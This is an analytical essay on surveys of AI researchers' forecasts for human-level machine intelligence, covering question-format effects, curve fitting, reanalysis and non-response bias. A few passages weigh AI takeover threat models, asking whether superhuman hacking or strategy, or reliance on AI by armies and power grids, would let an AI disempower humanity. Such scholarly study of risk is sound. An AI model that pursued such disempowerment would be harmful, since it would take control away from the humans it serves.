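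Slow adoption could explain a delay of decades. The RAND review gives the example of American factories, where electrification raised productivity across the sector two to four decades after firms first adopted it. A similar delay would account for a good part of the 69 years in the 2023 survey, but not all of them. Replacing workers in every occupation could take longer than electrifying factories.

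The wording about undisrupted science, the earlier questions and the confusion with adoption could all contribute to the gap, and together may well account for most of it. The results don't show how much each adds, so they don't show which date is closer to what researchers would say after careful thought. Another result from 2023 favors the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it. When the team projected that rate forward, the median area reached human level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI than to the 93 they gave for FAOL. But the projection covers only tasks that AI researchers already study, and many occupations involve other tasks.

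An author who cites only the HLMI date has therefore chosen one of two answers from the same population. The choice makes little difference to an argument that serious researchers expect advanced AI within decades, but it can greatly change the probability given for a particular year.

### What AI would have to be able to do

Even a perfect forecast of HLMI would not by itself show whether the arrival premise is true. Dung's version of the premise requires AI that would succeed if it tried to disempower humanity, and he thinks superiority in a few domains could be enough for that. None of the three surveys has a timing question about that capability, so an author who cites them has to judge how it relates to the capability respondents had in mind.

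The HLMI date may be too late. A machine that could break into any computer network and plan a war better than any general would not count as HLMI if it was worse than an electrician at wiring a house. It also would not count if it could do every task but cost more to run than human workers, although the cost might not matter to a government, or to an AI that had stolen the money. The RAND review notes that dangerous capabilities may come before artificial general intelligence, however it is defined, and gives cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion as examples. AI can be very dangerous in those fields without being able to take control of the future from humanity, so this only partly supports Dung's point.

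The HLMI date may also be too early, because winning a conflict with humanity is much harder than meeting the HLMI definition. Machines could meet it by being slightly better and slightly cheaper than human workers at each task. A country whose soldiers, engineers and spies were all slightly better than everyone else's could not conquer the world, because the rest of the world would have far more people, factories and weapons. If some AI remained under human control, humans would also have its help, whereas the HLMI definition compares machines only with human workers. Dung would presumably point to the machines' numbers and coordination, but the survey doesn't cover whether those advantages would be enough to win a conflict.

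The date may also be too early because ESPAI's definition uses the plural "machines". A thousand specialized systems could satisfy it together, one laying bricks and another drafting contracts, even if no single system could plan and carry out a takeover. Müller and Bostrom's definition is stricter in this respect, because it describes a single machine intelligence that can do most professions, but it is much weaker in other respects. An AI that was only as good as a typical human at strategy or hacking would need some other advantage to defeat the best human strategists and hackers, so Müller and Bostrom's date is more likely than ESPAI's to be too early for Dung's purpose.

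Both teams did ask how soon something more capable than HLMI would follow. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median probability of 10% that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and 75% within thirty. The most cited AI authors gave 5% and 50%, while participants at the conferences on artificial general intelligence gave 15% and 90%. The ESPAI respondents gave machines vastly better than humans at all professions a 10% chance of arriving within two years of HLMI and a 60% chance within thirty.

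These answers matter if only AI far beyond the human level could disempower humanity. The most cited authors' median year for an even chance of HLMI was 2050, and they gave an even chance that the next step, from HLMI to AI far beyond the human level, would take more than thirty years. Using 2050 as the date for AI that could overpower humanity would leave out that step. If, as Dung believes, superiority in a few domains could be enough, the necessary AI might exist before HLMI, and the next step wouldn't matter for the premise.

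The direction of the error therefore depends on what it would take to disempower humanity. The HLMI date is probably too late if a few superhuman abilities would be enough, and probably too early if only vastly superhuman AI could do it. Machine learning researchers have no special authority on this question, because the answer depends as much on armies, governments and infrastructure as on software.

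The HLMI date is more likely to be too late than too early for Carlsmith's first premise. His APS systems need to beat the best humans only at some tasks, and a later premise covers whether they would succeed in disempowering humanity. Machines that did every task better than human workers would probably include some APS systems. But "human workers" is ambiguous, and a respondent who took it to mean average workers was using a lower standard than Carlsmith's.

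ESPAI's emphasis on feasibility suits both arguments fairly well, because Dung and Carlsmith also separate what people can build from what they will build. It fits less well with the question of whether an AI could overpower humanity, because that may depend on how much people have already handed over to it. The same system might fail if it ran only on one company's servers and succeed if armies, power grids and factories already relied on it. If so, such an AI could become feasible years before it could disempower anyone.

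The HLMI question's assumption about science makes its date too early for Dung's premise, which has to allow for major disasters. The FAOL question fits better here because it has no such assumption. Its phrase "could be built" is also close to Dung's wording about what humanity is capable of building. But if many respondents were forecasting when machines will replace workers, their later dates partly reflect what they expect people to choose to do, which belongs to his second premise.

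## Reading the headline year through question format and aggregation

The headline year combines answers to two versions of the question, which produce different dates even though they use the same definition of HLMI. In 2023, respondents who were asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years earlier than respondents who were asked for probabilities. That gap is wider than the 13 years by which the headline date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

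### Years or probabilities

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of the two formats and, to avoid confusion, uses it for that person's whole survey. In the fixed-years format, the HLMI questions use dates 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, while the questions about occupations and single tasks use 50 years instead of 40. Grace and colleagues explain that the 40 got into an earlier survey by mistake and that they kept it for consistency.

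The question format shouldn't matter to someone with settled beliefs. A researcher who thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years writes "20" next to 50% in the fixed-probabilities format, and "50%" next to 20 years in the fixed-years format. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* describes the formats as "logically equivalent", except that they sample different points of a person's beliefs, but reports that respondents didn't treat them as equivalent. Respondents were randomly assigned to a format, so a large gap between the two groups' answers must come from the format.

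The fixed-years format gave later dates than the fixed-probabilities format in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2016 the team saw an effect of format in every question about dates and in its pilot studies. For HLMI in 2023, Grace and colleagues report that the forecast reached 50% after 17 years (2040) among people who saw fixed probabilities and after 34 years (2057) among people who saw fixed years. The headline year of 2047 lies between the two because the team gives both formats equal weight. Portfolio reports 2042 for the 2024 survey. That figure presumably blends the formats too, and if so, the fixed-years respondents probably gave a later date.

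*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) includes a table of the median raw answer to each question from 2023, before any curve fitting. Because these are medians, a cell need not describe any one respondent.

| Question | Fixed-probabilities format | Fixed-years format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
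| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

For HLMI, the fixed-years answers take twice as long as the fixed-probabilities answers to reach both 10% and 50%. For FAOL, the median fixed-years answer was only 10% at 50 years, the last date on the form, so there is no 50% year to compare. The fixed-years answers still put FAOL later. People who saw fixed probabilities typically put a 10% chance at 40 years and a 50% chance at 70, which implies well over 10% by year 50.

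The gap also appears for a more ordinary milestone, when machines can do a retail salesperson's job. The median respondent in the fixed-years format gave this a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of respondents in the fixed-probabilities format gave a year earlier than 2043 for the same 50% chance.

Anyone comparing surveys therefore has to check the question format as well as the definition. Müller and Bostrom used only fixed probabilities, the format that gives earlier dates in ESPAI. Their median of 2040 might have been much later if they had fixed the years and asked for probabilities instead. If AI Impacts had used only one format in 2023, its headline year for the same researchers would have been 2040 with fixed probabilities or 2057 with fixed years.

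The format doesn't explain the change between 2022 and 2023, though. The half of the 2023 sample with the longer forecast gave 34 years, which is still shorter than the 37 years from the whole 2022 sample. The team also compared only the fixed-probabilities respondents across the two surveys, and the difference was statistically significant (p = .0001).

### Why the formats might differ

One possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to start from a number already in view and adjust too little. At first sight, anchoring should lead respondents to give earlier dates in the fixed-years format, because they would take the 10, 20 and 40 years on the form as a hint about when HLMI will come. But they give later dates in that format.

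Anchoring on one's own first answer fits the gap between formats better. A respondent in the fixed-probabilities format starts with the year for a 10% chance, typically five years away for HLMI, and steps outward to 50% and 90%. If the steps are too short, the 50% year comes out too early. A respondent in the fixed-years format starts with the chance within ten years, typically 10%, and steps upward. If those steps are too short, the chance within 40 years comes out too low and the 50% year too late. If this explanation is right, asking first for the 90% year, or for the chance within 40 years, should shrink or reverse the gap.

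Respondents given fixed years may also have answered lower partly because they were reluctant to assign a high probability to something so radical. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap is just as visible for retail salespeople, where respondents were willing to give high probabilities. More than a quarter of those given fixed years said machines were 100% certain to be able to do that job by 2073.

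Psychologists who study forecasting had documented the effect before 2016, so it isn't peculiar to AI researchers. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, their work doesn't clearly show which format is more accurate. AI Impacts therefore combines the two, a sensible choice given this uncertainty. But if one format is much more accurate, the combination is worse than that format alone.

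### Asking for odds of one in X

Another study found that answer format can change estimates by far more than a factor of two. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates in 2023 how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe. Some of them first saw examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Katja Grace writes in her *FAQ* for AI Impacts that their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who got the usual question. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

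If AI researchers are like these graduates, ESPAI's 5% median for extinction or similar disempowerment might be little more than their way of saying "very unlikely" when they have to give a percentage. Grace thinks this is improbable. A respondent who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would write 5%. She also notes that many respondents gave 10% or more. It would be odd if those answers stood for tiny probabilities too, or if they were sincere while almost nobody sincerely meant something near 5%.

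She adds that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that even if it is real, nobody knows whether the prompted answers are more reliable than the ordinary ones. ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those from respondents who had thought little about them. If the 5% were a mistake that people correct when they think more, the first group's numbers should be lower.

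Her strongest point is the one about whole numbers, which defends the median well. She concedes that many of the 0% and 1% answers might be better written as tiny fractions of a percent, but that would not change the median. The argument from reflection is weaker because, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, people may think a lot about the subject because they already worry about it. The experiment is also weak in one respect, because it changed both the examples and the form of the answer, and an example like lightning could lower estimates whatever form the answer takes.

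The result matters less for arrival dates. A respondent choosing between 30% and 50% for HLMI within 40 years is far from the low end of the scale, where one in a million and one in a hundred are hard to tell apart. The problem is most likely to affect the low probabilities that fixed-years respondents gave for FAOL in the next decade or two, and those have little influence on the 50% year. Still, the experiment shows how far answers can move when people have no firm view.

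### From three answers to one curve

Before AI Impacts fits any curves, it cleans the answers. If a respondent wrote "2033" instead of a number of years, the team changes it to 10. In 2023, the team removed answers in which 196 people gave a lower probability for a later date than for an earlier one, which is impossible if each answer is the chance of arrival by that date. It replaced "never" with 100 million years.

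The team then fits the gamma curves. For respondent *i*, the curve gives the probability that HLMI has arrived within *t* years of the survey:

$$F_i(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k_i)} \int_0^{t/\theta_i} x^{k_i-1} e^{-x}\,dx$$

The number *k* sets the shape of the curve and *θ* stretches it along the time axis. Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The team chooses *k* and *θ* to minimize the sum of the squared differences between the three probabilities *p* in the respondent's answers and the heights of the curve at the same times:

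$$\sum_{j=1}^{3} \left(p_{ij} - F_i(t_{ij})\right)^2$$

The aggregate forecast, from which the team reads the 50% year, is the mean of the curves of all *n* respondents:

$$\bar{F}(t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

Averaging probabilities limits the effect of extreme answers, because a probability can't go below 0% or above 100%. Half of the sample named a 50% year directly, but a few extreme answers can dominate an average of those years. For FAOL in 2023, the mean of the raw 50% answers was about 784,000 years, although the median was 70. Roughly 390 people were in that group, and each answer of "never" counted as 100 million years, so three such answers would be enough to produce a mean of that size.

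### An example with three respondents

Suppose that three researchers answer in the fixed-probabilities format. Ana gives 5, 15 and 35 years for the 10%, 50% and 90% chances. Ben gives 7, 21 and 49 years. Carla is much more skeptical and gives 100, 300 and 700. A gamma curve with *k* = 2 passes within one percentage point of all nine answers, if *θ* is about 8.9 for Ana, 12.5 for Ben and 179 for Carla. For that shape the formula simplifies to

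$$F(t) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{t}{\theta}\right) e^{-t/\theta}$$

so anyone can check the following figures with a calculator.

| Years ahead | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 | 68% | 50% | 1% | 40% |
| 28 | 82% | 65% | 1% | Just under 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 11% | 70% |
| 246 | 100% | 100% | 40% | 80% |

The three individual 50% years are 15, 21 and 300 years away, so the median is 21. The averaged curve is only at 40% by then and reaches 50% about seven years later, because Carla's probability is still almost zero and the other two must be well above 50% to offset it. A headline of "28 years" would match nobody's answer, and two of the three researchers expect HLMI sooner.

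Suppose Carla had instead answered 1,000, 3,000 and 7,000 years, ten times her original figures. The median wouldn't change, and the average would reach 50% only about four months later, since her curve was already close to zero at that point. The year when the average reaches 80% would move from 246 years away to about 2,460. With Ana and Ben at 100%, the average is at least two thirds, but it can't reach 80% until Carla's curve reaches 40%. The middle of an averaged curve is fairly stable, but a skeptical minority can push its upper part almost any distance into the future.

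The two summaries differ only modestly in the ESPAI results for HLMI. The paper on the 2016 survey gives 2061 as the 50% year of the averaged curve. When it compares its respondents with those of another survey, it gives 2057, apparently the median of their individual dates. For 2023, Adamczewski took the median of the individual curves instead of the mean and got a very similar 50% year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which calls 2047 "the median", is therefore roughly right about the number, but the two methods could differ more in another survey.

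### Dates beyond the last question

A fitted curve has a value for every year, including years that no respondent considered. This hardly matters for the HLMI headline, because 2047 was only 24 years away, well within the 40 years that the form covered. The time to reach 50% can also be estimated without the curves. Fixed-years respondents gave a mean probability of 34.7% within 20 years and 54.6% within 40. A straight line between these points crosses 50% after about 35 years, almost exactly when the fitted curves do.

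The FAOL headline of 2116, by contrast, lies 93 years ahead. The fixed-years half of the sample was asked about no year later than 2073, and the mean of their answers for that year was only about 25%. Everything their curves contribute after 2073 is extrapolated and depends on the shape of the gamma curve.

The median answers in the earlier table were 0%, 2% and 10% within 10, 20 and 50 years. If one respondent had given all three, a gamma curve could fit them to within a percentage point and would reach 50% after about 160 years. A lognormal curve, another common choice for waiting times, would fit them just as closely but reach 50% after about 230 years. The respondent would have given no reason to prefer either curve.

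The risk is smaller for the sample as a whole than this example suggests. The other half of the FAOL respondents named a 50% year, and Adamczewski tried several families of curves without changing the aggregate dramatically. But all of these curves continue smoothly from the last answer. A respondent might instead think that full automation will come this century or not at all, and the fixed-years form would not reveal this.

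The same caution applies to HLMI when an author uses a figure other than the headline year. Half of the respondents gave no answers about years after 2063. The aggregate curve's figure for 2100, the date in Dung's argument, therefore rests partly on extrapolation, although the 50% year doesn't.

### What a reanalysis changed

AI Impacts published Adamczewski's report in December 2024. It also published *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a short post by Ben Weinstein-Raun, who co-wrote the original survey paper. The post announces Adamczewski's report, so the two are not independent checks.

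Adamczewski kept the data but replaced the gamma curves, took a median instead of the mean, pooled the answers about HLMI and FAOL, and showed how widely respondents differ.

Adamczewski objects to the gamma curve because it has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two of a respondent's points but usually not all three. Most of the fits are acceptable, but in the worst 15% or so, the curve fits two points closely and ignores the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, where the fitted curve gives 99.98%. This is partly because the fitting uses squared differences, which give an error of five percentage points the same weight near 99% as near 50%, although it changes the odds far more near 99%. Adamczewski instead used curves of his own design that pass through every point. Their mathematics is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves so that others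 can repeat the calculation. The aggregate hardly moved, and he admits that he doesn't fully understand why.

Using the median of the individual probabilities in each year, instead of the mean, makes more difference. The median curve starts lower than the mean curve and later overtakes it. In the example with Ana, Ben and Carla, the median curve is Ben's and reaches 80% after about 37 years. The contrast is strongest for FAOL. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%, so few respondents gave an answer close to the mean.

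He rates his confidence in this change as "very low" and doesn't claim that the median is better. He chose it because it gives the same answer whether one combines the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which many specialists recommend and which gives extreme answers more weight. It combines forecasts of 1% and 10% into about 3.2%, and forecasts of 0.1% and 10% into about 1%, whereas the ordinary mean is close to 5% in both cases. But a single answer of 0% or 100% makes the geometric mean 0% or 100% too, and many ESPAI respondents gave those answers. When he capped the extremes to avoid this, he found that the ordinary mean behaves roughly as if nobody's probability could be below 10% or above 90%. AI Impacts' method therefore heavily discounts respondents who are confident that HLMI is near or that it is far away.

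The table compares his result with the original method.

| Question | Method | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI | Mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled | Median of Adamczewski's curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The paper itself gives 2116 for the 50% year of FAOL.)

The years in which the forecasts reach 80% probability show how much a skeptical minority can delay a mean forecast. Under the original method, which uses a mean, the FAOL forecast doesn't reach 80% until 2843. The pooled forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than the original forecast for HLMI alone, even though it gives half its weight to the much later FAOL answers.

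The 50% year moved from 2047 to 2073 almost entirely because Adamczewski pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers. His other changes barely move the 50% year for either question taken separately. The later date therefore results from treating the two questions as asking about the same event and giving them equal weight, not from correcting an arithmetic error behind 2047. Adamczewski has only "moderate" confidence on this point. If many respondents took FAOL to be about adoption, or about something else that the HLMI question leaves out, the pooled date mixes answers to different questions, and it isn't clear what event it refers to.

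He has a practical reason for pooling, which is that people remember one number and, if a paper offers two, can pick the one they like. He looked at 20 works that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, among them *Artificial intelligence: Arguments for catastrophic risk*, and the seventh gave both. Seven is a small sample, but it suggests that readers seldom see the later FAOL date.

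Adamczewski would also prefer that authors replace the 50% year with two points on the curve, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. Where there is room, he adds the spread of opinion. For automation by 2048, the middle half of respondents ranged from a 1% chance to a 60% chance. The shaded band around the aggregate in the original paper's graphs is much narrower because it shows only how precisely the team has estimated the average. It shrinks as more people respond, even if they disagree as much as before, but a casual reader could mistake it for the range of opinion.

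Small choices in the calculation can also move the date. The 2022 survey's 50% year for HLMI moved from 2059 in the first report to 2060 in the next paper, which Grace and colleagues attribute to minor changes in the code and better data cleaning. Adamczewski writes that AI Impacts plans to use his code for later surveys. The code can reproduce the original method as well as his own, so a difference between 2042 and 2047 can show a change of opinion only if both years come from the same settings.

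## Judging who answered the survey

An aggregate forecast describes only the researchers who replied, and about nine in ten of those AI Impacts invited in December 2024 did not. If the nonrespondents would have given much later dates, the forecast of 2042 does not reflect what AI researchers as a whole expect, however well the team combined the answers it had. Readers cannot tell whether nonrespondents think differently from the low response rate, which critics tend to cite, or from the thousands of answers, which defenders tend to cite.

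### The invitation lists

A survey team draws its invitations from a list called the sampling frame. For ESPAI 2023, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 authors from the six venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses didn't work. For the 2022 survey, they wrote to a random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML because they had split the addresses with a different survey.

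Such a list includes every paper author the team can reach, and many are early in their careers. The median career length among the 2016 respondents was six years, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* ESPAI can therefore support claims about researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, but not about the world's leading AI experts.

The list also leaves out everyone who never became an AI researcher. People who believe that machines will never do much are less likely to choose a career in machine learning, which would skew the results even if every author on the list answered. This is one reason to take seriously the warning about optimists in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

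The four venues the team added in 2023 apparently didn't bring in people with views different enough to move the forecast. Authors at NeurIPS and ICML made up 58% of the 2023 respondents, and Grace and colleagues found that their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

### Response rates and what they count

The table counts everyone who sent in an answer, including, where the teams kept them, people who stopped partway through.

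| Survey | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Completed or analysed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom: conference on philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | – |
| Müller and Bostrom: conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% | – |
| Müller and Bostrom: Greek AI society | 250 | 26 | 10% | – |
| Müller and Bostrom: most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | – |
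| ESPAI 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% | 296 analysed for forecasts |
| ESPAI 2022 | About 4,300 | 738 | 17% | 536 completed |
| ESPAI 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | 2,650 completed |
| ESPAI 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% | 1,580 analysed |

(The 4,300 for 2022 is what the published rate of 17% implies. The 18,459 for 2023 leaves out the addresses that didn't work.)

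A higher response rate doesn't always make a survey better. Müller and Bostrom heard from 31% of the people they invited, three times the rate of ESPAI 2024. But participants at the conferences on artificial general intelligence received a fifth of the invitations and gave more than two fifths of the answers. Participants at the philosophy conference and the most cited authors had medians of 2048 and 2050, so the large share of answers from the artificial general intelligence conferences is probably why the overall median was as early as 2040.

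In Zhang's survey, 228 of the 524 respondents gave no usable forecast: 214 left the forecasting questions blank, 12 gave probabilities that didn't rise over time, and 2 entered text where a number belonged. *Forecasting AI Progress* correctly gives a response rate of 20%, but its date of 2060 is based on the remaining 296 respondents, or 11% of those invited. A technical error left some questions out of the questionnaires sent to part of the sample, which may explain some of the blanks. Other respondents may have found the dates too hard to guess, and nobody knows which years they would have named.

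For ESPAI 2024, dividing the 1,580 analysed answers by the 19,874 invitations gives a response rate of 8%, which understates the true rate. The 472 respondents whom the team removed should never have been invited, and the same is presumably true of many people who didn't answer. If mistaken invitations were equally common among respondents and non-respondents, only about 15,300 of the invitations that Portfolio reports were correct, and the response rate is still only 10%.

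Only 1,714 of the 2,778 people in the 2023 ESPAI survey have an answer on HLMI, largely because the team gave each question to a random part of the sample. AI Impacts reports that on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The most skipped question, about when the job of AI researcher could be automated, still got answers from 90%.

In 2022, 27% of respondents left the survey before the end, compared with 5% in 2023. The HLMI question came first, so these dropouts matter less for the headline forecast year than for answers to questions near the end.

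### What a low response rate implies

Suppose that 10% of the researchers invited to a survey answer it, and that half of those who answer expect HLMI before 2045. Of every 100 people invited, 5 give an early date, 5 give a late one and 90 give none. The share of everyone invited who would give an early date could then be anywhere from 5%, if all 90 would have given a late date, to 95%, if all 90 would have given an early one.

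In general, if a share *r* of those invited answer, and a share *p* of the respondents expect HLMI before the chosen year, the share *P* of everyone invited who expect this lies between two limits:

$$rp \le P \le rp + (1 - r)$$

The distance between the limits is 1 − *r*, the share of people who didn't answer. The range would still run from 10% to 90% with a response rate of 20%, and from 25% to 75% if half of all researchers answered. No survey of this kind can settle the matter through its response rate alone. The same limits apply to an aggregate forecast, because it is a mean of probabilities. The 2024 respondents gave HLMI a mean probability of 50% by 2042, but the mean for everyone on the list could be anywhere from about 5% to 95%.

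Having many answers doesn't narrow this range. With 1,580 answers, the usual margin of error for a share near one half is about 2.5 percentage points either way, but that calculation treats the respondents as a random sample of all researchers. Ten thousand answers at the same response rate would shrink the margin but leave the limits at 5% and 95%.

Those limits are hard to believe, though. They require everyone who stayed silent to agree, while the people who answered are evenly divided. For a more realistic picture, one can ask how far a moderate difference between the two groups would distort the result. If *q* is the share among people who did not answer, the error is

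$$p - P = (1 - r)(p - q)$$

If 50% of respondents but only 40% of nonrespondents expect HLMI before 2045, a survey with a 10% response rate overstates the share among everyone invited by 9 percentage points. With a 50% response rate, it overstates the share by 5 points. A low response rate doesn't make the two groups differ, but it makes the survey's error almost as large as any difference between them.

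The 2023 aggregate forecast rises by roughly one to two percentage points a year around 2047. If the researchers who didn't answer would have given probabilities ten points lower throughout, the forecast for everyone invited would be 8.5 points lower and would reach 50% about four to nine years later. Finding out whether nonrespondents would have answered differently requires evidence about them.

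### Looking up the people who did not answer

Researchers leave public records, so a survey team can learn something about those who ignore its emails. After the 2016 survey, the ESPAI team looked up 406 respondents and a random sample of 399 non-respondents on academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar. (The paper's headline count of respondents is 352.)

| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
| --- | --- | --- |
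| Mean number of citations | 2,741 | 4,528 |
| Mean years in the field | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| Women | 5% | 10% |
| First degree in Asia | 31% | 34% |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* calls the differences between respondents and non-respondents small, but this understates them, since respondents had 40% fewer citations. Neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so having fewer senior researchers did not necessarily change the forecast date.

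Zhang's team found a similar pattern in 2019. Respondents had lower h-indexes than non-respondents and were more likely to work in academia. (A researcher with an h-index of 20 has written 20 papers cited at least 20 times each.) *Forecasting AI Progress* reports no evidence of "concerning levels of response bias".

The 2016 result is less reassuring because the team could test whether citations predict dates only among people who answered. Highly cited researchers who make time for a survey about the future of AI may think differently from those who ignore the invitation.

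Zhang's team also produced a more direct test, perhaps unintentionally, when it surveyed the 2016 respondents again three years later. Of the 352, 84 answered (24%), and the team could use 49 of the answers to compare forecasts. Those who didn't answer the second time had already given their opinions in 2016, so the two groups' views can be compared. In 2016, the 49 had given HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2062, while Zhang's team recalculated the date for the whole sample as 2058. The people willing to answer twice had therefore expected HLMI slightly later than the full group. If enthusiasts were more likely to keep answering, their date would have been earlier. But a difference of four years among 49 people could easily be chance, and everyone in the comparison had answered at least once, so this is weak evidence about researchers who never answer.

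Asking respondents what their colleagues think would not show what the researchers who didn't answer believe. Grace (2017) reports in *Some survey results!* that predictions in the 2016 survey varied a lot, yet more than half of the respondents guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI will exist.

### Where respondents studied

Researchers' forecasts vary much more with where they took their first degree than with how often they are cited. In 2016, the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of advanced AI within 30 years among respondents who had taken that degree in Asia, and within 74 years among those who had taken it in North America. For the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. Many of the respondents from Asia had since moved elsewhere to study or work.

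As with any averaged curve, a very skeptical minority could account for part of the 74 years. It can't account for the whole gap, because when Zhang's team compared individual respondents' dates in 2019, those who had studied in Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those who had studied in North America. Respondents from Asia also gave significantly earlier dates in the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI rounds.

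The gap doesn't appear in every forecast. In 2016, both groups thought machines could replace truck drivers in a little over ten years. Respondents who had studied in Europe gave the earliest date for replacing AI researchers, 80 years away, while those from Asia said 109.

AI Impacts found that people who studied in Asia responded to the 2023 ESPAI at 84% of the overall rate. They tend to expect advanced AI earlier than other respondents, so the survey gives their dates too little weight. Katja Grace infers that an unbiased survey would give an earlier date for advanced AI.

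She is probably right about the direction, but the correction is small. If 40% of the researchers invited had studied in Asia, and their mean probability of HLMI by 2047 was 30 points above everyone else's, they would make up about 34% of the respondents. The aggregate forecast for 2047 would then be about two points too low, which would make the forecast date one or two years too late. Researchers who had studied in Asia were more underrepresented when Zhang's team wrote again to the 2016 respondents. They made up only 14% of those who answered, compared with 29% of those who did not answer. This may be why the people who answered both times had already expected HLMI a little later in 2016.

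Women also responded in 2023 at only about 66% of the overall rate. They made up only about one in ten of the researchers on the list, and gender did not significantly predict HLMI dates in the 2016 survey, so their lower response rate probably has very little effect on the headline year.

### How far Grace's defense applies to dates

Grace wrote her *FAQ* for AI Impacts in October 2025 to answer critics of ESPAI. Most of it concerns the answers about extinction and the suspicion that people who worry about AI were more willing to take part. She points out that respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else. That is a good reply to the suspicion, but only other parts of her defense bear on whether the predicted dates are too early or too late.

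In 2023, the team offered $50 to a randomly chosen 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group answered at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Payment attracts people with no special interest in the subject, which makes the sample more typical for questions about both extinction and when advanced AI will arrive. It presumably attracts students more than well-paid senior staff, which would fit the respondents' lower citation counts.

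Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 492 left without answering anything. Roughly 15,200 others never opened it, so the questions cannot have put off the great majority of non-respondents.

Those people saw the invitation, if they read their email at all. Grace stresses that it was vague. It was vague about extinction, but it described the topic as "the future of AI progress", which is what the HLMI question is about. A researcher who considers such predictions pointless could have deleted the message for that reason, and may well expect HLMI later than someone who finds them exciting. The invitation also linked to earlier surveys, and the abstract of the 2016 paper is mostly about when machines will reach various milestones. The invitation's wording therefore does less to prevent selection bias in the HLMI dates than in the extinction results. The 2016 invitation was better in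 this respect, because it didn't mention the survey's content or goals.

The respondents most interested in AI timelines were too few to shift the average forecast much. In 2023, 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. Even if all of them had been certain that HLMI would arrive by 2047, the mean probability among the rest would still have been 46%. The effect could be larger if people with milder interest were also more likely to respond. In 2016, 8% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and another 31% had thought "a lot" about it.

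Some researchers refuse to take part on principle. In 2024, the team included a link where people could explain why they didn't want to participate. Only twelve did, and two of them said they wanted, among other things, to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as long-term risks getting attention at the expense of "systemic problems". Grace says this could mean that something like 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, but she doubts the share is that high and expects the effect on the results to be small either way.

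A pessimistic assumption would be that 10% of the non-respondents in 2023 refused because of their opinions and gave HLMI no chance by 2047, while the others held the same views as the respondents. If so, the mean probability of HLMI by 2047 among everyone invited would fall from 50% to about 46%, and the year when that mean reaches 50% would be two to four years later. That delay is small compared with the 17-year gap between the forecasts from the two question formats.

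Grace also defends the response rate as normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26% and predicts about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. Her team therefore did at least as well as expected, but even with a normal response rate, the researchers who answered could hold very different opinions from those who didn't.

She accepts that non-response bias is hard to eliminate, and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see what effect this has. If researchers who took part only for the larger sum gave the same dates as everyone else, there would be much less reason to worry about those who still refuse.

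### An objection that a better sample would not answer

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to using AI researchers as forecasters. They criticize the 2023 ESPAI survey for treating respondents as people with "privileged access to relevant knowledge", and argue that questions about probabilities reveal little about how diverse and uncertain researchers' views are. They also point out that the organization behind the survey series focuses on existential risk. Drawing on the sociology of technology, they expect the people closest to a technology to be more uncertain about it than people one step removed.

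This objection concerns what researchers can know, so even a perfect response rate wouldn't answer it. It is strongest against an author who uses the survey as evidence of when HLMI will arrive, because that use depends on researchers being skilled forecasters. It is much weaker against an author who only reports what researchers think.

The complaint that the survey hides disagreement among respondents is fair mainly when an author quotes only the headline year. Respondents can express uncertainty by spreading their three answers over decades or centuries, and Grace and colleagues plot a sample of individual curves next to the average.

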